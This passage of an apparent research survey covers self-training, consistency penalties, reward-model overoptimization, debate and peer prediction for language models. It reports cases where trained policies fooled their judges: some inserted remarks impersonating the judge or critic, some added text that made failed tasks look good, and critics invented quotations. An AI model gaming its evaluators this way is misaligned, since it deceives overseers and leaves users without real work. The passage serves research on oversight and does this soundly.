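The other difference is whether the labels change during training. Shafayat and colleagues took a single majority vote with the original model, stored the results, and trained against these fixed labels. Training became much more stable, with accuracy about as good as before. Suppose the stored label is "0" for 1% of the problems. A model that always answers "0" then gets an average reward of 0.01, whereas with labels from its own latest votes it gets 1. A policy trained against a separate judge can only exploit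 mistakes that the judge makes, but when the labels come from the model's latest votes, training also changes the judge. Fixed labels preserve the original model's mistakes, however, so a model that reproduces those labels perfectly is exactly as accurate on the training problems as the original vote.

Stopping training early can also avoid the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a little ground truth, correct answers to 1% of DAPO, was enough to choose a stopping point. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes later safeguards, including using a slowly updated copy of the model to supply the labels and intervening before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. According to the survey, the reward still depends on the model's own answers. An outside check can break this dependence.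 *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a software tool to correct common but wrong answers.

### Making answers agree with verdicts

One can also compare a model's answers with its own judgments of them, rather than with one another. This helps if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, give the example of ChatGPT, which in September 2023 answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". They call the model a generator when it answers and a validator when it checks.

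A validator that always approves would agree with every answer. To prevent this, Li and colleagues sometimes asked the generator for a deliberately wrong answer, which the validator had to reject. In other tasks, the validator had to choose between two options in random order. The researchers kept only the cases where the generator and validator agreed, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process using data from the improved model. The table shows averages I calculated from their results for Alpaca-30B on six tasks, including arithmetic, trivia and rewriting text in a given style.

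| | Consistency | Generator score | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1% | 63.9% | 79.9% |
| Round 1 | 85.9% | 76.4% | 87.2% |
| Round 2 | 93.0% | 77.5% | 88.2% |
| Round 3 | 94.1% | 73.9% | 88.4% |

Accuracy improved mostly in the first round, while consistency kept rising. The third round lowered the average generator score. On a task of changing one number in an equation to reach a new total, the generator's accuracy rose from 44% to 63% in the first round and fell to 48% by the third, although consistency on that task ended at 97%.

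The gains are real because agreement selected better training data. If the generator is right with probability g, the validator with probability v, and their errors are independent, the share of right answers among the cases where they agree is

gv / (gv + (1 − g)(1 − v)).

This exceeds g only if v is above one half. On arithmetic, g was 66% and v was 72%, which gives 83%, matching what Li and colleagues measured for the generator. In the smaller Alpaca-7B, the generator and validator were each right only about 40% of the time. Filtering raised the accuracy of the generator's training data by only 3 points. Fine-tuning on that data lowered the generator's accuracy from 39% to 37%, though the validator improved.

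Later work sought agreement across many possible answers, including ones the model would rarely give. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained the validator to rank answers in the same order as the generator. Consistency improved greatly, but performance sometimes fell sharply. On trivia questions with Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between the generator's and validator's scores rose from 0.19 to 0.57. But the share of correct answers that the generator ranked in its top 100 fell from 89% to 45%, and the share that the validator accepted fell from 64% to 40%.

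One problem is that the two scores should not always match. Helium and oganesson are both correct examples of a noble gas, so a good validator accepts both, but a generator will name helium far more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this in a method called FLORA. One version scores an answer y by

log P(y | a request for a correct answer) − log P(y | a request for an incorrect answer),

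so that a word's general frequency roughly cancels. Another version subtracts the answer's log-probability without any question. FLORA then trains the generator to rank answers as the validator does, and also trains both on some answers with known correctness.

The table compares FLORA with fine-tuning on labelled answers alone. Each cell gives the AUROC for how well the generator ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, followed by the correlation between generator and validator. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and HumanEval tests programming. The FLORA column shows whichever version had the higher AUROC.

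| Task and model | Untrained | Labels alone | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 / 0.36 | 0.74 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.63 |
| HumanEval, Gemma-4-31B | 0.73 / 0.22 | 0.85 / 0.29 | 0.94 / 0.76 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.66 / 0.30 | 0.94 / 0.56 | 0.89 / 0.69 |

In the first two rows, FLORA improved both accuracy and consistency. In the third, it made the model more consistent than labels alone did, but less accurate. The choice of correction also matters, since the other version of FLORA lowered the AUROC on IFEval with Gemma-2-9B to 0.61. All these figures concern the ranking of answers that the researchers supplied. The researchers did not show that the model's own first answers had improved.

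### Making two internal rewards agree

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, apply a consistency penalty to two reward signals inside one model. One signal is the model's verdict when asked which of two answers is better. The other is

β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

which measures how much more likely training has made answer y to question x, compared with a reference model. When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on its own verdicts in the ordinary way, the two signals disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as two coin tosses would.

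The method, SCIR, penalises disagreement between the two signals. When one signal is at least moderately confident, the penalty pulls the other toward it. A further term penalises uncertainty, as in contrast-consistent search, so the signals cannot agree simply by both staying at 50%. The model then learns only from pairs on which the signals agree.

After three rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model compares its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%. Scores on MMLU and the GSM8K mathematics problems hardly changed. Another learned judge therefore preferred the model's answers more often, but there was no sign of better knowledge or reasoning, although Zhou and colleagues point out that their training data had little to do with either test.

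The consistency penalty accounts for only part of the gain. In the third round, the win rate rose from 18.5% to 24.9% with the full method and to 22.7% without the penalty. Some evidence suggests that the signals also became better judges. On RewardBench, they were more accurate where they agreed than either was overall. With an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, accuracy on the agreed pairs rose from round to round under SCIR and fell under ordinary self-rewarding. That model's win rate rose from 22.1% to 28.8%, 34.8% and then 35.0%, so it had almost stopped improving by the third round. Zhou and colleagues did not train for longer, and both signals change as the model trains, so a later collapse remains possible.

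## When a model is trained to please the judge

A separate, fixed judge avoids the shifting labels of majority-vote training, but a model can still raise its score by finding answers the judge overrates. This happens even without training, whenever someone generates many answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest.

### Choosing the best of a thousand answers

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to a question and a judge gives each one a score made up of

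quality + shared error + varying error.

The three parts are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The varying error would average out over many wordings of the question, but the shared error would not. An answer can score highest because it is good or because either error happens to raise its score.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The score has a variance of 3, so the best score averages 3.24 × √3 ≈ 5.6. The three parts vary equally, so each contributes a third of that. At best, training for consistency removes the varying error and lowers the variance to 2.

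| Judge | Best score | Quality | Shared error | Varying error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of error | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Shared error only | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Perfect | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |

Making the judge perfectly consistent closes a little under a third of the gap between the original judge and a perfect one. The shared error in the chosen answer increases from 1.9 to 2.3, because shared error now accounts for half the variation in scores instead of a third.

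*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the general rule behind this calculation, which implies that stricter selection always helps. For example, the answer that the original judge scores highest out of a million would have an expected quality of 2.8. But in the paper's experiments, quality eventually fell as the score kept rising, so real errors must differ from the ones this calculation assumes.

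### Rare errors and errors the policy can seek out

A small change to the model can produce the fall. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that adds 10 points to the consistent judge's score but is unrelated to the answer's quality. The highest-scoring of 10 answers then has an expected quality of about 1.1, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 1.6. With 1,000 answers, the figure drops to about 1.0, because there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed, and a flawed answer almost always wins.

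Reinforcement learning can do more damage than selection, because a policy rewarded for a few flawed answers may eventually write nothing else. Its average quality is then 0, the same as before training. If the flaw also makes answers worse, average quality falls below 0. A consistency check misses the flaw if the flaw adds 10 points to the judge's score under every wording.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, meaning extremely large errors are rare but not vanishingly so. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without limit as the threshold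 rises.

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which is based on KL divergence, does not solve the problem. Suppose the original model writes a certain answer once in a million attempts, and the judge wrongly gives that answer 10,000 points. A trained model that writes it 1% of the time gains about 100 points on average. Its KL divergence is less than 0.1, whereas choosing the best of 1,000 answers produces a divergence of about 5.9.

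Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and both seemed to have light tails. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings of text, but the original model was so unlikely to write these that using them would have required a large divergence from it for almost no reward. These results are only weakly reassuring, because the favourable theorems assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a different drift penalty that limits the influence of extreme scores. Limiting the score itself also rules out unbounded errors, but experiments with ten-point scales show that it doesn't prevent reward hacking.

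### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were the first to measure this decline systematically. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then optimised a policy against the smaller models. With d as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gain in gold score followed

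d(α − βd) for the best of n answers, and
d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

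Larger reward models and more labels gave better results, but a penalty on drift only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues did not expect their policies to actively manipulate the reward model, because the models were too weak, and they warned that the scaling laws might not hold for stronger ones.

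More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that under simple assumptions the achievable gain is at most roughly

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log M),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of relevant comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%. In their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold score closely followed the square root of log M.

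The limit applies to any way of training the reward model on the comparisons, so under these assumptions a consistency penalty could not raise it. But the proof treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to that of any other. In reality, a label for one answer also gives information about its paraphrases, and a consistency penalty might help a reward model use that information.

### High agreement on fixed answers

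The gold model in these experiments was also a learned judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with language-model judges, and some of the policies learned to mislead the gold-standard judge.

The researchers, at Meta and Yale, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores from about 164,000 examples. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. They then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward

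1 − (ŝ − s)²/81,

where s is the gold-standard score and ŝ is the smaller judge's score. The largest possible error is 9 points, which makes the reward zero.

Liu and colleagues then trained three small models to write answers that these judges would score highly. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold standard on 738 fixed examples (100 is perfect) and the gold-standard scores of the models trained against it.

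| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking criteria from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | high |

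Agreement on fixed examples did not predict the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while the one with the lowest produced policies that the gold-standard judge rated highly. Nearly all the policies eventually received scores close to 9 from the judge they trained against. Among the judges that did not reason, larger ones delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak, but they did not prevent the hacking. A KL penalty did not prevent it either.

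The high gold-standard scores were also misleading. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently failed to do the ordinary tasks users requested, and added text that led the judge to rate the failure as a good answer. The gold-standard judge still gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to counter the trick.

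The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, a third judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares models' answers, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. The effect was weaker on the benchmark's harder prompts, where the policy scored 39%, and policies built from the other two models did worse on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same company, so they may share more weaknesses than two unrelated judges would.

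Judges trained to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning may also have learned its mistakes, which would explain the results in the table. A policy that exploited those mistakes would score well with both judges. The reasoning judges trained without imitation had different weaknesses, so exploiting them did not raise the policy's gold-standard score. Without the manual inspection, the gold-standard scores would have made the imitating judges look successful.

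The squared-error reward could not have prevented this. It trains the judge to match the gold-standard score only on the kinds of answer in its training data, which other models had written. Suppose one training answer in 100,000 uses some trick, and the judge overrates that answer by the full 9 points. The judge's average reward falls by only 0.00001. Once a policy has learned the trick, it may use it in every answer, and the judge will overrate each one by 9 points. Even a judge that matched the gold standard on every answer would repeat the gold standard's mistakes.

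*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used school mathematics problems with known answers and found that judges given only instructions, with no special training, were easy to exploit. The policies exploited them with ordinary wrong solutions rather than anything elaborate.

### Why more judges do not settle the matter

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give longer answers higher scores, longer answers may be better, or the judges may share a bias. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is anything calculated from them, including how much the judges disagree. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

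A panel does reduce errors that are specific to one judge. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean score is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. When ρ is 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5. In another, a panel of five reward models chose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. It picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points better than the same reward models did individually on average. There was a correct answer to find in 37% of cases. The model writing the answers was very weak, so these percentages may not carry over to better ones.

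Theory and experiments on training agree with this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that averaging more and more unbiased reward models can bring a policy as close as one likes to the result of training on the true reward, but does not remove mistakes the models share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that panels reduced reward hacking, especially when their members had been pretrained separately, but that some exploits still worked on every member. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was trained against several evaluators. Its accuracy at school mathematics rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, so its tricks evidently worked on more than one evaluator. Another option is to give the judge new information about each answer, for example from an opponent who looks for flaws, as in debate.

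### Judging answers from newer models

A judge can lose accuracy even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems by four weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems. They then tested the judges on solutions by five stronger, mostly newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each comparison paired a right and a wrong solution from the same model, so the correct verdict was known.

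Combining three base models with three training methods gave nine judges. All nine were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions than on the weaker models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Difficulty alone does not explain the drop, because eight of nine judges trained on the stronger models' solutions were more accurate on them than on the weaker models' solutions. This retraining raised accuracy on the stronger models' solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and the judges were nearly as accurate as before, or more accurate, on the weaker models' solutions. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were also less accurate on problems they had not seen in training, by up to 10 points.

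These solutions came from models that had never trained against the judges. A policy in reinforcement learning also drifts away from the judge's training data, but in a direction that raises its score, so the judge would probably lose more accuracy. Collecting new labels during training should help, because the judge then learns from the policy's current answers. Gao and colleagues made the same point about reward models in 2022.

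A judge tested on too few examples can seem more reliable than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions were tuned on 15 sets of code until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full collection of 54, it agreed 51.9% of the time. In the same project, a judge gave higher scores to text containing certain keywords, and an automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with a block of them. This raised the scores without adding anything meaningful to the explanations.

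### Whether consistency training makes a judge harder to exploit

There is little direct evidence on this. The closest test comes from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, who trained a reward model to minimise

(R(x, y) − s)² + 10(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²,

where s is the labelled score for answer y, and y′ is a paraphrase of y. The second term is the consistency penalty. They then tested the reward model on a benchmark in its original form and after changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as typos, paraphrases and different formatting.

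| Category | Ordinary training: original → altered | With the penalty: original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty made the reward model less accurate on the original questions in all four categories, but more accurate on the altered ones in three of them. Training on the paraphrases as ordinary extra examples, without the penalty, gave lower accuracy on the altered questions in all four categories, so the extra text alone does not explain the gain. The penalty also helped with kinds of alteration that were not in the training data.

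Wu and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers, and in some tests fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers. A language-model judge preferred the results from the penalised reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. The simple selection model predicts an improvement from removing the varying error alone, which raises the expected quality of the chosen answer from about 1.4 to 1.7. The result therefore doesn't show that the penalised reward model had fewer shared errors to exploit. The language-model judge is also a learned evaluator and may share some of those errors.

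A paraphrase penalty could help or hurt over longer training. A policy chooses its own wording, so if the reward model scores paraphrases differently, the policy can easily raise its score without improving its answers. The penalty should prevent some of these gains. But it also makes the score less noisy, which could help the policy find the reward model's remaining errors sooner. One could test this by training two reward models on the same labels, only one of them with the penalty, running long reinforcement learning against each, and comparing the policies on problems with known answers.

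## Adding an opponent who looks for flaws: debate training

A consistency penalty applies the same short list of checks to every answer and misses any error they don't cover. Debate replaces the list with an opponent, a second model that argues against the answer. The judge sees both the answer and the argument before deciding. The opponent can look for flaws specific to that answer, and it can keep learning as the policy changes.

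Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They proved that a judge with little computing time can settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone, if both debaters play perfectly. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes a weakness that Barnes pointed out in 2020. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller ones so that nobody, including an honest opponent, can find the faulty one. Newer protocols avoid this for "stable" problems, where small errors about the parts don't overturn the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) extends the guarantee for these problems from the average case to the worst case.

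The proofs assume that both players play well, which training may not achieve. Guan and Hou trained one model to break claims into parts and another to estimate the probability of each part, using a Brier score as the second model's loss. The estimates did not reliably improve, and the first model barely changed. They attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives and the training process. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and often broke claims into unrelated parts, so stronger models might do better.

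### Training a solver and a critic together

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate at Google DeepMind with larger models and competition-style mathematics problems. A solver writes a solution, a critic writes a short objection, and a judge decides whether the solver's final answer is right. The judge gives eight independent verdicts. The solver's reward is r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six verdicts favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

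A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles and learns from both. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed throughout training. On its own, the judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

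In a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic need not be honest, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. The critic should attack every solution as hard as it can, and the solver should learn to write solutions that withstand these attacks.

When the solver trained against the judge without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the solver must count the possible typing orders after lunch. It assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128.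 The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The judge accepted the solution, which included the remark "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the critic's name).

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with training on correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on correct answers. The estimated probability that debate had a higher peak than the judge alone was 99.9%, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. There were also few training runs, with four for debate, three for the judge alone and one for correct answers.

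More usefully, accuracy with debate levelled off after the peak instead of falling. This matters because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. The judge also stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. On that measure, unlike plain accuracy, a judge gets no credit for accepting everything.

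Part of the delay may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the judge-only learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver's solutions. Slowing the judge-only training to the same pace would show how much of the stability comes from the critic.

The critic did sometimes find real mistakes. In one transcript, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It answered about 15.86, but the correct value is about 15.97. The critic objected that reaching the solver's value would require a cubic equation to have three positive solutions, when it has only one real solution in that case. The judge ruled against the solver. Paraphrasing the solution would not have exposed this error.

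### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably does this by default. They prevented it by limiting objections to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising the critic for going over. The limit also stops the critic from fully explaining a subtle error, and nobody yet knows how much harm that does.

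Even with the limit, the critic used capitals and bold type and criticized ambiguous wording in problems. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it received reward only for winning.

Whether this damages the solver depends on the gap between a, the probability that the judge accepts a right solution after hearing the critic, and b, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. As in the ranking of models, the solver's average score rises with its accuracy at a rate of a − b, which is its incentive to be right. Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.4. If the critic learns to make all solutions look worse, a might fall to 0.5 and b to 0. The incentive is still 0.5, although the judge's accuracy falls from 84% to 60% when 80% of solutions are right. But if the critic persuades the judge to reject almost every solution,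 a and b are both close to zero, and being right barely raises the solver's score.

This could explain the results of a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in that experiment became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results partly to the task. Wells and colleagues' model could solve most of the problems and correctly judge most of the solutions before training, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement.

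In one of Kenton and colleagues' own tests, the solver's accuracy and the judge's also diverged. Using a weakened judge, they told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The solver learned to ignore its instructions, and its peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate with that judge. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were worse. However, prompting models to mislead the judge creates only a mild form of misalignment. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate can fail if the two players are already misaligned enough to cooperate against the judge.

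### What the judge does with an objection

Debate helps only if the judge can use the objection. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations from the solver's solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, and accuracy came close to that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. A reply made no difference with the normal judge.

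Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran two studies of debate without any training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) added mathematics. Their critic could agree with the solver, so this was closer to assisted grading than to a contest. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 for each set of information it was given.

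| Task and models (debaters / judge) | Answer alone | With the solver's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
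| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate helped in five of the eight cases, but their baseline is a judge shown the solver's defence, which often made the judge worse. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, one critique helped substantially in four cases and made little difference in the other four. For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate only undid the harm from the defence. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing in any case.

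In the original five pairings, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss-20B judge worked through the code itself in 82% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the solver's side, but in 31% when it saw a full debate. Even judges that benefited seem to have relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is because critics make mistakes on harder questions. The judge and critic also came from the same model family, so they may make the same errors.

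A critic that can identify correct solutions may still fail to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues separately trained the critic with correct labels. It learned to classify solutions well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy, or that the judge rarely changed its verdict.

### Whether the critic has to keep learning

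Debate training costs more than asking a fixed model for a critique, so it matters whether the critic must learn along with the solver. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 by selecting from samples instead of training. For each of 28 programming, logic and formal-proof questions, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. With J(y, c) as the judge's score for solution y after critique c, the ideal solver and critic together produce

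max over y of (min over c of J(y, c)).

The solver picks the solution that does best against its most damaging critique. The researchers could make either player stronger by letting it choose from more samples.

On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the decline in accuracy, but choosing the most damaging critique made no measurable further difference. A reply from the solver helped on programming and logic but hurt on formal proofs, where letting the solver think longer helped more than adding debate.

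Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion because, in their early training runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The different methods may explain the disagreement. Sampling treats each question separately, so a solver cannot learn a trick on one question and use it on all the others. The solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did learn such a trick, which was to impersonate the judge. A fixed critic may be enough until the solver learns tricks that the critic overlooks. The Arcadia Alignment team also note that their samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

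### Letting an outside check settle the objection

In the experiments above, an objection succeeds if the judge accepts it. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the critic to name one specific flaw, which an external validator then checks. For a biography, the critic flags one claim as false, and the validator compares it with Wikipedia. For a program, the critic proposes a test that it predicts the program will fail. The critic earns 1 if the validator confirms the flaw, and otherwise the solver earns 1.

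The solver and critic again play a max–min game, but the payoff is now R(x, y, c), which is 1 if answer y to question x meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is fully correct exactly when the smallest R over all requirements is 1. A perfect critic would always name a requirement that the answer fails, if there is one, so only the named requirement would need checking.

When used to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write eight-sentence biographies, this method needed about 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for a method that checked every fact. It raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact reached 86.7%, and training against a conventional reward model reached 72.3%.

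If the validator is reliable, the outside check rewards the critic for true objections and not for false ones, regardless of how persuasive the objections are. An experiment by Wu and colleagues on a smaller model suggests that an adversary is not enough without this accurate feedback. When they replaced the validator's results with random labels, the model's accuracy fell to 60.7%, below the 61.9% it had before training.

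Their evidence that the critic must keep learning is mixed. The smaller model's biographies were slightly more accurate with a fixed critic than with a trained one (82.5% compared with 81.7%), but they contained fewer correct facts (17.8 on average instead of 21.6) because the solver had partly learned to say less. In programming, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. But the programs trained with the fixed critic solved 92.1% of HumanEval's 164 problems, only two fewer than those trained with the other critic (93.3%).

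The method works only where an external validator can check the critic's claim, and the validator's mistakes affect the training. FactScore checked the biographies during training and also measured their accuracy afterwards, so any false statements it accepts would raise both the reward and the reported accuracy. The programming benchmarks are a more independent test, and the gains were smaller on them. The average score of an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests.

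## Peer prediction: scoring an answer by what it reveals about other answers

In RLAC an outside validator settled each objection, but many questions have no such validator. Peer prediction uses another participant's answer instead. The method comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules under which self-interested people reveal what they know. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) summarises their idea as rewarding a report for how well it predicts a peer's report, as measured by a proper scoring rule.

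### Two observers of one coin

A coin lands heads 90% of the time. After one toss, Ann and Ben each glance at it. Each has an 80% chance of seeing the correct side, independently of the other. An organiser who cannot see the coin wants to know what they saw. The table gives the probability of each pair of observations.

| | Ben sees heads | Ben sees tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sees heads | 58% | 16% |
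| Ann sees tails | 16% | 10% |

Suppose the organiser pays Ann a dollar whenever her report matches Ben's. If she sees tails, the chance that Ben also saw tails is 10/26, or 38%, so she does better by saying heads. If both always say heads, they match every time, compared with 68% of tosses when both report honestly. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because neither person can gain by changing their own report, and the reports contain no information about the coin. Majority-vote training collapsed in a similar way when models ended every solution with the same number.

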